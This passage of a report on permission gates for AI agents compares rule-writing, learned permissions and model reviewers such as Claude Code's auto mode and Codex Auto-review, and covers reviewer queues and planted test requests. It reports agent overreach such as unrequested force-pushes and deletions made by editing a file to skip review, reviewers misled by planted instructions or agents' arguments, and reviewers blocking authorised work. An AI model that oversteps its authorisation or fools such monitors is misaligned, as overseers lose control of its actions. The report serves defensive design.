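| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a request appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules removed about two-fifths of the requests but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for the actions and their order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. The rules didn't reliably save time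 either, though they might over a longer period, since people write them only once.

The rules failed mainly because they settled so little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four. This is what happened to the 245 cases of overreach in their group:

| Rule | Cases of overreach | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
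| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had approved 133 of the 148 actions that ran. The rules that settled a case in advance blocked 31 of 46 (67%), which is slightly better than approving every action. That comparison is weak because 20 of the 31 blocks came from ten people who had ruled out access to private information.

The rule-writers' high approval rate is harder to explain. They saw requests only where they had chosen "ask", so the strictest people were missing from some of the figures. This explains at most part of the gap. Even if the rule-writers had rejected every case that their rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still well above the 40% among people who were asked about every action. They may have approved more readily because choosing "ask" already felt like a precaution, but the study didn't test this.

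Removing harmless requests didn't make people stricter, either. Overreach made up 39% of requests when people reviewed every action, about 52% when they wrote rules and 70% when a model screened requests, yet the people who reviewed every action approved the smallest share of the overreach. The session may have been too short for participants to notice the difference. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch more overreach just because a sandbox or a rule has removed the harmless requests.

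The website assigned the first participants to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people solely for the rules group. Among the 94 participants from the random stage, the gap was larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules, and the interval for the gap runs from 10 to 40 points.

The setting is a greater limitation. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a fictional day, with no money or messages of their own at risk. They could set rules for only four broad categories, and most of these mixed useful actions with overreach, which made "ask" a reasonable choice. The exception was private information, where "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without stopping any useful work. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

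Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly high levels of control, so a company can't judge its rules by asking users whether they feel in control. Yan recommends showing people examples of what a rule would cover and estimating how many requests an "ask" rule would create. After a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could also suggest an "allow" rule for that recipient alone.

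### Learning rules from past answers

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Twelve were designed to reduce what users have to specify, for example by accepting plain language or predicting permissions from the task. None fully combined low effort with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

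*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing a certain folder. It then scores the action from 0 to 1 using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary the developer can inspect later, and those below 0.20 need approval. Each approval or denial changes the weights used in scoring, so five approvals for one file make later requests about it less likely. A developer can withdraw this trust for one topic without resetting the rest.

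The test of Hedwig used invented developers. After learning from a cautious developer's answers, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a language model judged to need approval, plus two that didn't. Claude Code, with the same preferences in a written file, asked about two of the four. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each result comes from one run with 11 changes, so the test shows how the method works but not how well it would serve real developers.

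In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data they would let an imaginary assistant share with various tools. Their system then predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

The predictor got 85.1% of the decisions right. Participants had agreed to share in 69% of the tested cases, so always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes. It reached 94.4% on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident.

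The system would still have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, and when it was wrong, it usually withheld something the person would have shared. The test was also easier than real use because it included only requests that participants had answered with "always share" or "never share." They gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again.

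Even a system that perfectly predicted users' decisions would reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues measured whether their system agreed with the user, not whether sharing the data was necessary.

Fatigue makes past approvals even less trustworthy, which is why Salerno and colleagues warned against treating them as preferences. A third of the practitioners they surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One described seeing many similar requests and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." This person's approvals look the same as a careful reviewer's, so a system that learns only from approvals will relax its checks equally for both.

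Hedwig shows how easily this could happen. In its test, a developer who approved at least 90% of requests got fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests on average, so the typical user would qualify, as would someone who approves every request without reading it. Hedwig partly guards against this by also recording how carefully a developer reviews changes and keeping stricter checks on security-sensitive files, but its test didn't include an inattentive developer.

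Learning rules from rejections is safer than learning them from approvals, because a mistaken "ask" rule creates unnecessary requests, while a mistaken allow rule could let a bad action run unseen. The shop could therefore let repeated rejections add an "ask" rule automatically, but use approvals only to draft an allow rule. Someone who hasn't been answering requests all day should then look at examples of what the draft would permit and decide whether to adopt it.

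### Rules for the refund agent

The table below gives the shop's standing rules. Each allow rule limits the possible damage and expires on a set date unless someone renews it. The amounts are examples for the shop to replace with its own.

| Rule | Scope | Limit | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow small refunds after a two-hour delay | The order in the complaint, original card only | $25 per customer per month and $500 per day across the shop | 1 February 2027 |
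| Allow refunds for a recalled batch of kettles | Orders on the shop's recall list, with no earlier refund or replacement | $62 per kettle, 40 kettles, $2,480 in total | 31 January 2027 |
| Allow confirmation emails | A fixed text sent to the address on the order, after a refund has gone through | One email per refund | 1 March 2027 |
| Allow scripts that sort complaints | A sandbox with no network access and a copy of the day's complaints, without names or addresses | Ten minutes per script, and the shop deletes the copy each night | 1 June 2027 |
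| Ask about other refunds and emails | Anything that no other rule covers | One action per approval | 1 March 2027 |
| Deny refunds to a different card | Every customer and every amount | No exceptions for the agent | 1 June 2027 |

The recall rule allows refunds above $25 because the shop has already decided to refund everyone with a faulty kettle. The agent doesn't have to judge the customer's story, and a planted instruction can't add an order to the list. The email rule could remove the most requests. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and confirms each by email, reviewers would otherwise see 200 emails that differ only in the name, order number and amount.

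These two rules wouldn't work if the shop just added them to its existing ones, because its gate checks ask rules before allow rules. A $62 refund for a recalled kettle would still match the ask rule for refunds above $25. The shop can solve this by giving the agent separate tools for recall refunds and confirmation emails. Each tool would accept only an order number, and ordinary code would fill in the amount, card and address. The ask rules would then apply only to the general refund and email tools.

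If no one renews an allow rule by its review date, the gate should go back to sending those requests to a reviewer. A deny rule should stay in force until someone removes it, because otherwise a missed review meeting could allow fraud. At each review, an employee can check how often the agent used the rule, how close it came to the limit, and whether any of those actions led to a complaint. If the agent made only three recall refunds in January, the shop can let the rule lapse and send any further ones to a reviewer.

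## Letting a model review requests first

Rules and sandboxes can't settle every request in advance. For example, whether an agent may delete a branch of code depends on what the user asked for in ordinary language. An automatic reviewer can read such a request and decide whether to allow the action, block it or pass it to a person. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026.

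### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and the automatic reviewer sees only the last.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review. Programmers usually keep these files under version control, so they can inspect and undo a bad edit.
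3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The review has two steps. First, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it receives the same material again and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the software can reuse most of the computation from the first step.

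The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved it earlier. The software also removes the results of tool calls, since planted instructions arrive in them. If a web page contains instructions to post a password file to a website and the agent follows them, the reviewer doesn't see the page, only an attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned.

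This protection also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. When Anthropic tested other arrangements, adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach. With only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

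The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate program scans them first and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. The reviewer also examines any task that one agent hands to another before the second agent starts. The second agent receives its instructions as though they came from the user, which would make any task look authorised.

The design treats the user's messages as the source of authority. That suits a coding agent, whose user usually owns the work. At the shop, though, the messages come from customers, who can't authorise their own refunds. An automatic reviewer for the refund agent would need to use the shop's refund policy as its authority and treat a customer's message as a claim to check.

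### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. This limits how many variations an agent can try in order to get an action through. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

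Nobody is available to approve requests during an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. According to *permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, the agent now continues working without the blocked action. A company that relied on the limit to stop unattended agents would need its own way to stop them.

What users write can also change the reviewer's decisions. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks uploads of code until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when the software compresses older messages, as Yue's was. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule when a block must be guaranteed.

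### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured each step separately, using the ordinary calls and real cases of overreach described earlier, plus synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, among 10,000 ordinary calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

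The second step can only release actions that the first step flagged, so it reduces wrongful blocks but can't reduce misses. Without it, auto mode would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls instead of 40, which would make the product tiresome to use.

When the reviewer missed an action it should have blocked, it had typically treated a related instruction as consent. In one example from Anthropic, a user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

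The same mistake could happen at the shop. If an employee tells the agent to "sort out Mrs Lee's complaint", the reviewer might accept a refund for every order Mrs Lee has placed, because the refunds relate to the complaint.

The documentation now describes a stricter standard for consent. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user must also name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. These rules address the typical miss, but the results Anthropic published in August don't include a new test on the 52 cases.

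Those cases are weak evidence anyway. The 17% miss rate is 9 of the 52, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% by chance alone. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first step, so the results are probably better than they would be on new cases.

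### Evidence from later use

In August, Anthropic published a comparison based on real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety system had already flagged these sessions for review, and they came only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible local change, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

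Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or what caused a flag.

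Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where serious harm is possible, and manual approval will look worse than it is. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An auto mode session may therefore contain more actions and more chances for harm, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

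Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks matters most because it means Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received.

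Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode or any other safeguard, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Willison would like more independent confirmation of the result.

### From option to default

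On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, and that administrators of large organisations would be notified before the change reached them.

Current versions of Claude Code now start interactive sessions in auto mode, both in a terminal and in the VS Code editor, on every plan and through every cloud provider. Ganglani (2026) reported this on 23 November in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval, as do unattended runs unless someone selects another mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

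The reviewer also runs on a newer model, having moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Claude Sonnet 5 by default now. Some rules have become stricter, but at least one has become looser. In March, auto mode blocked uploads directly to a project's main branch. According to the current documentation, it now allows them unless the contents break another rule. A company that wants a person to check those uploads should write its own ask rule, because updates can change the default.

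### An outside test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst published results for auto mode. They wrote 128 requests about deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each test environment contained both things the agent was allowed to change and similar things it had to leave alone.

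The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode dealt with them as follows.

| Actions | Unsafe actions that ran | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by the reviewer (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the reviewer (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits show a weakness in the second tier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it opened the project file that listed them and removed the entries. Auto mode treated this as ordinary editing and allowed it. The agent used the tool it had and wasn't trying to avoid review. The shop would face the same problem if its payment system processed refunds from a spreadsheet that the agent could edit.

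The reviewer also did badly on the actions it did see. It missed 15 of 30 unsafe actions in the job-cancelling tasks and 17 of 22 in the branch-deleting tasks. Both kinds of action resemble the incidents that Anthropic gave as examples of what auto mode should block. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacts to broad commands, such as one that deletes several branches at once, without checking whether the user authorised each target. It often can't check, because the list of who owns which branch or job is a tool result, and the software removes tool results from what the reviewer sees.

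The reviewer blocked 25% of unsafe actions in the simulated high-risk environments, compared with 12% in low-risk ones, but its wrongful blocks also rose from 9% to 35%. It blocked more actions overall without getting much better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, since they designed their requests to be ambiguous while Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work. The test environments also made unreviewed edits more likely, because the usual commands were often hard to find. The study used one agent model and ran each request once. A language model judged the actions, though it agreed with a person on 44 of the 50 actions they both checked. The results date from April, before Anthropic's later changes. Even so, the study is good evidence that a reviewer's error rate depends heavily on the requests it receives,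 so a company can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own agent.

In other tests, the opposite error has been more common. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes a study called SteerBench-Work, in which models judging a proposed action held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox without review. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a new website, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

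*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have required a request to the user for each of the other 720. Instead, a reviewer model approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times rather than 720.

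The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes attacks that delete or alter data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases and the two companies' test sets differ, so these figures don't show that Codex has a better reviewer than Claude Code.

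Unlike auto mode, Auto-review shows its reviewer the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls. The reviewer can also look things up, so it could check who owns "job abc123" before deciding. But this access exposes it to planted text and the agent's arguments. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer, which suggests the reviewer stopped many attacks but far from all. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterward.

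Auto-review also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, a gap like the one Ji and colleagues found. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### Adding "ask" as an answer

Auto mode and Auto-review normally allow or block an action, and turn to the user only after a problem. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model that chooses "execute", "ask" or "refuse" for every action. It refuses actions that would be wrong whatever the user wanted. It asks when an action might be fine but the user's intention or the target is unclear.

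The model assigns a probability to each answer. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the action doesn't run. Otherwise, the software compares the other two:

*q* = *p*(execute) ÷ (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

If *q* is at or above a threshold, the action runs; otherwise, the software asks the user. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for "execute", 0.35 for "ask" and 0.10 for "refuse". Then *q* is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.35), or about 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5 the action runs, but with a threshold of 0.68 it needs approval. The designer can make the gate more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining the model. In the tests, the threshold that gave the best balance was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

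Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 example actions, most of them in working copies of office software such as chat, file sharing and health records. Two language models labelled each example, and the researchers resolved their disagreements. The researchers trained Safety Sentry on most of the examples and tested it on the rest.

| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
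| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way, while the other models had only written instructions. On an email service left out of the training, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and it asked before 16.5% of the actions it should have run without asking. The shop should expect a similar drop if it uses such a model on refunds without training it on refund cases.

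The test also contained far more risky actions than ordinary work does. Only 38% of the examples called for "execute". Suppose instead that 10 out of 10,000 actions need approval and the rest are harmless. At the error rates in the table, Safety Sentry would ask about roughly 500 harmless actions to catch 9 or 10 that need approval. A higher threshold would catch slightly more but also ask about more harmless ones.

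The model can take a user's preferences into account. One set of tests included notes about the user that changed the right answer, such as a note from a cautious user who wants to confirm anything irreversible. Safety Sentry was right in 87.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56.5%. But some of the notes simulated an attacker telling the model to ignore a safety limit, so stored preferences need protection from tampering.

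The three systems make different choices about what to review and what to do when in doubt.

| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Safety Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Those that no rule settles, except read-only actions and project edits | Those that need approval to leave the sandbox or use certain tools | Every tool call |
| What it sees | User messages, tool calls and the project's instruction file | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages | The task, earlier actions and their results, and notes about the user |
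| Usual answers | Allow or block | Allow or deny | Execute, ask or refuse |
| When it turns to a person | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer option, or after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Whenever the answer is "ask" |

### Why a flag doesn't ensure a rejection

Passing every flagged action to a person isn't necessarily safer than letting a model block it, because the person can approve a bad action that the model would have stopped. The advantage is that the person can allow actions that the model flagged by mistake, and has only a few requests to read.

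Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are bad. With auto mode's March error rates, the reviewer would flag about 8 of the bad calls and 40 harmless ones. The table shows what happens next under three arrangements. The table's 60% catch rate and 6% wrongful rejection rate are close to those in Yan's study, and its 14% catch rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers.

| What happens to the 48 flagged calls | Bad calls stopped, out of 10 | Harmless calls stopped |
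|---|---|---|
| The model blocks them all | About 8 | 40 |
| A person who catches 60% decides | About 5 | About 2 |
| A person who catches 14% decides | About 1 | Unknown |

The person may pay more attention to a flagged request than to an ordinary one, which would improve the results in the lower rows. But five out of six flagged requests in this example are harmless, so the person would soon learn that flags are usually wrong. Even if a higher share were bad, the person might still approve many of them. In Yan's 113-person study, participants approved 46% of the overreach that a model had passed to them.

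Blocking is therefore the better default when the agent can easily try another way, as it often can with code. The user still needs a way to overrule a mistaken block. Codex lets the user select a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry. The automatic reviewer checks the action again before the retry, and this time it can see that the user approved it. Selecting an action from a list takes more effort than clicking "approve" on a request that interrupts other work, so users are less likely to do it by reflex.

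Asking an employee makes more sense than blocking a request when a wrongful block would do real harm. If the reviewer blocks a refund that the shop owes, the agent has no other way to pay the customer, so the reviewer should send doubtful refunds to an employee. The screen should show the specific problem, such as "the customer mentioned one kettle, and this refunds two", because a bare warning gives the employee nothing to check.

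### The typical user or a fixed rule

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with how people actually handle approval requests. Its paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and many users had already turned approval off. For those users, a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is still an improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

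Michael and Roesner object to making users choose between constant requests and a model whose decisions they can barely see or control. They examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often faced this choice. For instance, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. They found no way to prevent this except to block the tool completely. This criticism applies less to auto mode in Claude Code, since users can turn it off.

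Michael and Roesner favour deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code applies a policy and gives the same answer every time. A model can give different answers to the same question, and an attacker may be able to influence it. They also count asking the user about each action as deterministic enforcement, but the user's answers aren't predictable, even though the software asks every time. Michael and Roesner, too, warn that people who face many requests grant too much.

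The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different requests in mind. Code can reliably enforce "never refund to a different card", and there is no good reason to let a model reconsider that rule. But code can't decide whether "clean up old branches" includes the ones on the shared server, so a request like that must go to a model, go to a person or be blocked. Anthropic's comparison is relevant to such requests. It is weaker as an argument for a universal default, because an average over all users doesn't show the effect on careful ones, who may lose protection when they accept the new setting.

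Making a reviewing model less opaque is easier than making it more predictable. OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows, and Claude Code can print its full list of default rules. Users can add to both. But when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it usually names the rule that applied without explaining how the action broke it.

Both companies recommend combining the methods. OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't a guarantee and should complement a good sandbox. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers keep more decisions for themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck interviewed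 only customers who were happy with the product, which makes these exceptions more notable.

The shop could divide its requests in a similar way. Fixed rules would still deny refunds to a different card. An automatic reviewer could decide on refunds between $25 and $62 without involving an employee, as long as code capped the total at $500 a day. Even if the reviewer missed every bad request, the shop couldn't lose more than that. An employee would still have to approve larger refunds and individually written emails, but the automatic reviewer could check them first and hold any that break the shop's policy.

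## Staffing the review queue and testing it

Even a gate that sorts requests well leaves some for a person to review. That reviewer must know enough to spot a bad request and have enough authority to reject it.

### Who should answer

The user who gave the agent its task knows what they asked for, so they are well placed to notice when the agent goes beyond it. But they may not understand what a command will do, or have the authority to approve changes to other people's work. A specialist understands the effects but didn't see the conversation, so the approval request has to include the user's original instruction.

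| Reviewer | Suitable for | Must know | Must have authority to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Actions on the user's own files, messages and money | What the action will do, in plain words | Stop the agent, and speak for everyone the action affects |
| A specialist | Actions on shared systems, customers' money or sensitive data | The original instruction, the system and the company's policy | Check the records first, and refuse a senior colleague's request |
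| Two people | Very large payments and deletions that nobody can undo | The same as a specialist, from each person's own reading | Block the action alone |

At the shop, the customer starts the task and gains from the refund. The reviewer should therefore be an employee who can open the order and payment records, and whose pay doesn't depend on how many refunds they clear.

Suppose two reviewers check each request, and one rejection is enough to block an action. If each independently catches 60% of bad requests, 16% get past both, so the pair catches 84%. If each also wrongly rejects 6% of harmless requests, the pair wrongly rejects nearly 12%. Real pairs will probably catch less than 84% of bad requests, because they read the same screen and each may rely on the other. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that studies have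 had conflicting results on whether a second person reduces misses when targets are rare. The gate should at least hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

The EU's AI Act requires something similar for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

### How long requests wait

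The simplest model of a review queue has one reviewer. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and the reviewer can answer μ an hour, the average time in hours from a request's arrival to its answer is

*W* = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

as long as λ is smaller than μ. Suppose a reviewer can answer 50 requests an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At 40 arrivals an hour, each request takes 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. At 48 arrivals it takes half an hour, although the workload has grown by only a fifth.

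| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 2.4 minutes | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 6 minutes | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 12 minutes | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 30 minutes | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 60 minutes | 49 |

Some requests take much longer than the average. At 48 an hour, one in 20 takes more than 90 minutes.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that most answers are quick and a few are slow, and that the reviewer takes requests in order and works without breaks. It also describes the queue after it has settled, which at 48 requests an hour takes longer than a working day, so a queue that starts empty each morning will be shorter than the table suggests. If requests arrive in bursts, for example after a faulty batch of kettles, the queue will be longer.

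Suppose several agents share this reviewer. Each makes four requests an hour and starts on another complaint while it waits. Ten agents produce 40 requests an hour and get answers in 6 minutes on average. With twelve agents, the average rises to 30 minutes. With a thirteenth, 52 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by about two an hour until someone intervenes. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the backlog can't exceed the number of agents, but the agents spend more time idle.

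Adding a second reviewer to the same queue at 48 requests an hour cuts the average wait from 30 minutes to under 2. Two teams that each have one reviewer and 48 requests an hour can halve their average wait to about 15 minutes by sharing a queue, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

### Why a busy queue discourages reading

When 48 requests arrive an hour and a reviewer spends 72 seconds on each, the average wait is 30 minutes. If the reviewer spends 60 seconds instead, the wait falls to 5 minutes, and a reviewer who spends 75 seconds never catches up. A manager who judges reviewers by waiting times therefore rewards them for skimming.

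A more informative screen also makes requests wait longer. If 100 requests arrived each hour and the mean decision times equaled the medians that Hossain and colleagues measured, switching from the conventional request to the ledger would raise the average wait from about half a minute to about seven minutes.

The shop should first time reviewers on cases they get right, to learn how long careful reading takes. It can then hire enough people that each is busy no more than about 80% of the time. If the queue still grows, the software should stop agents from starting new work or call in another reviewer. Otherwise the extra requests may also make reviewers less careful with later ones, as in Turan's simulation.

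Reviewers also need breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. The study shows how early a decline can begin, but ten minutes isn't a rule for approval gates, because screeners look at images much faster than the shop's employee reads refunds.

### Planting requests with known answers

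A company can't learn its catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows about the bad requests that everyone missed. It can instead plant harmless test requests whose right answer it knows. At the shop, this might work as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team writes a test, such as a $124 refund for a customer who complained about one of two $62 kettles.
2. The software adds the test to the queue at a random moment, on the same screen as every other request.
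3. The reviewer answers. The test has no working payment password behind it, so approving it can't move money, even if another safeguard fails.
4. The software records the answer and the time it took. It then tells the reviewer that the request was a test and what was wrong with it.

Changing the refund to $62 should count as a catch, since it prevents the loss. To measure wrongful rejections, the shop also needs tests that look odd but deserve approval, such as a second valid refund to the same customer.

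Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the screen shows that it was a test. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, which discusses radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The best evidence that such tests measure real performance comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners found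 only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected images, so their scores probably overstate how many real prohibited items they would find.

Planted tests may also make reviewers better at the job. Becker and colleagues had students search a screen for rare target letters. In one experiment with 81 people, adding planted targets raised the share of other rare targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Most of the benefit seemed to come from expecting more targets, though people who got feedback on the planted ones found more overall. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted projected images, compared with those that hadn't.

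The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. People became much better at finding the letter that made up most of the planted targets. In another experiment, they got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Letters are far simpler than refunds, but the result suggests a risk. If every test at the shop has a wrong amount, reviewers may learn to check amounts and still miss a refund to the wrong person.

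### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects all 60 planted bad requests. If the reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

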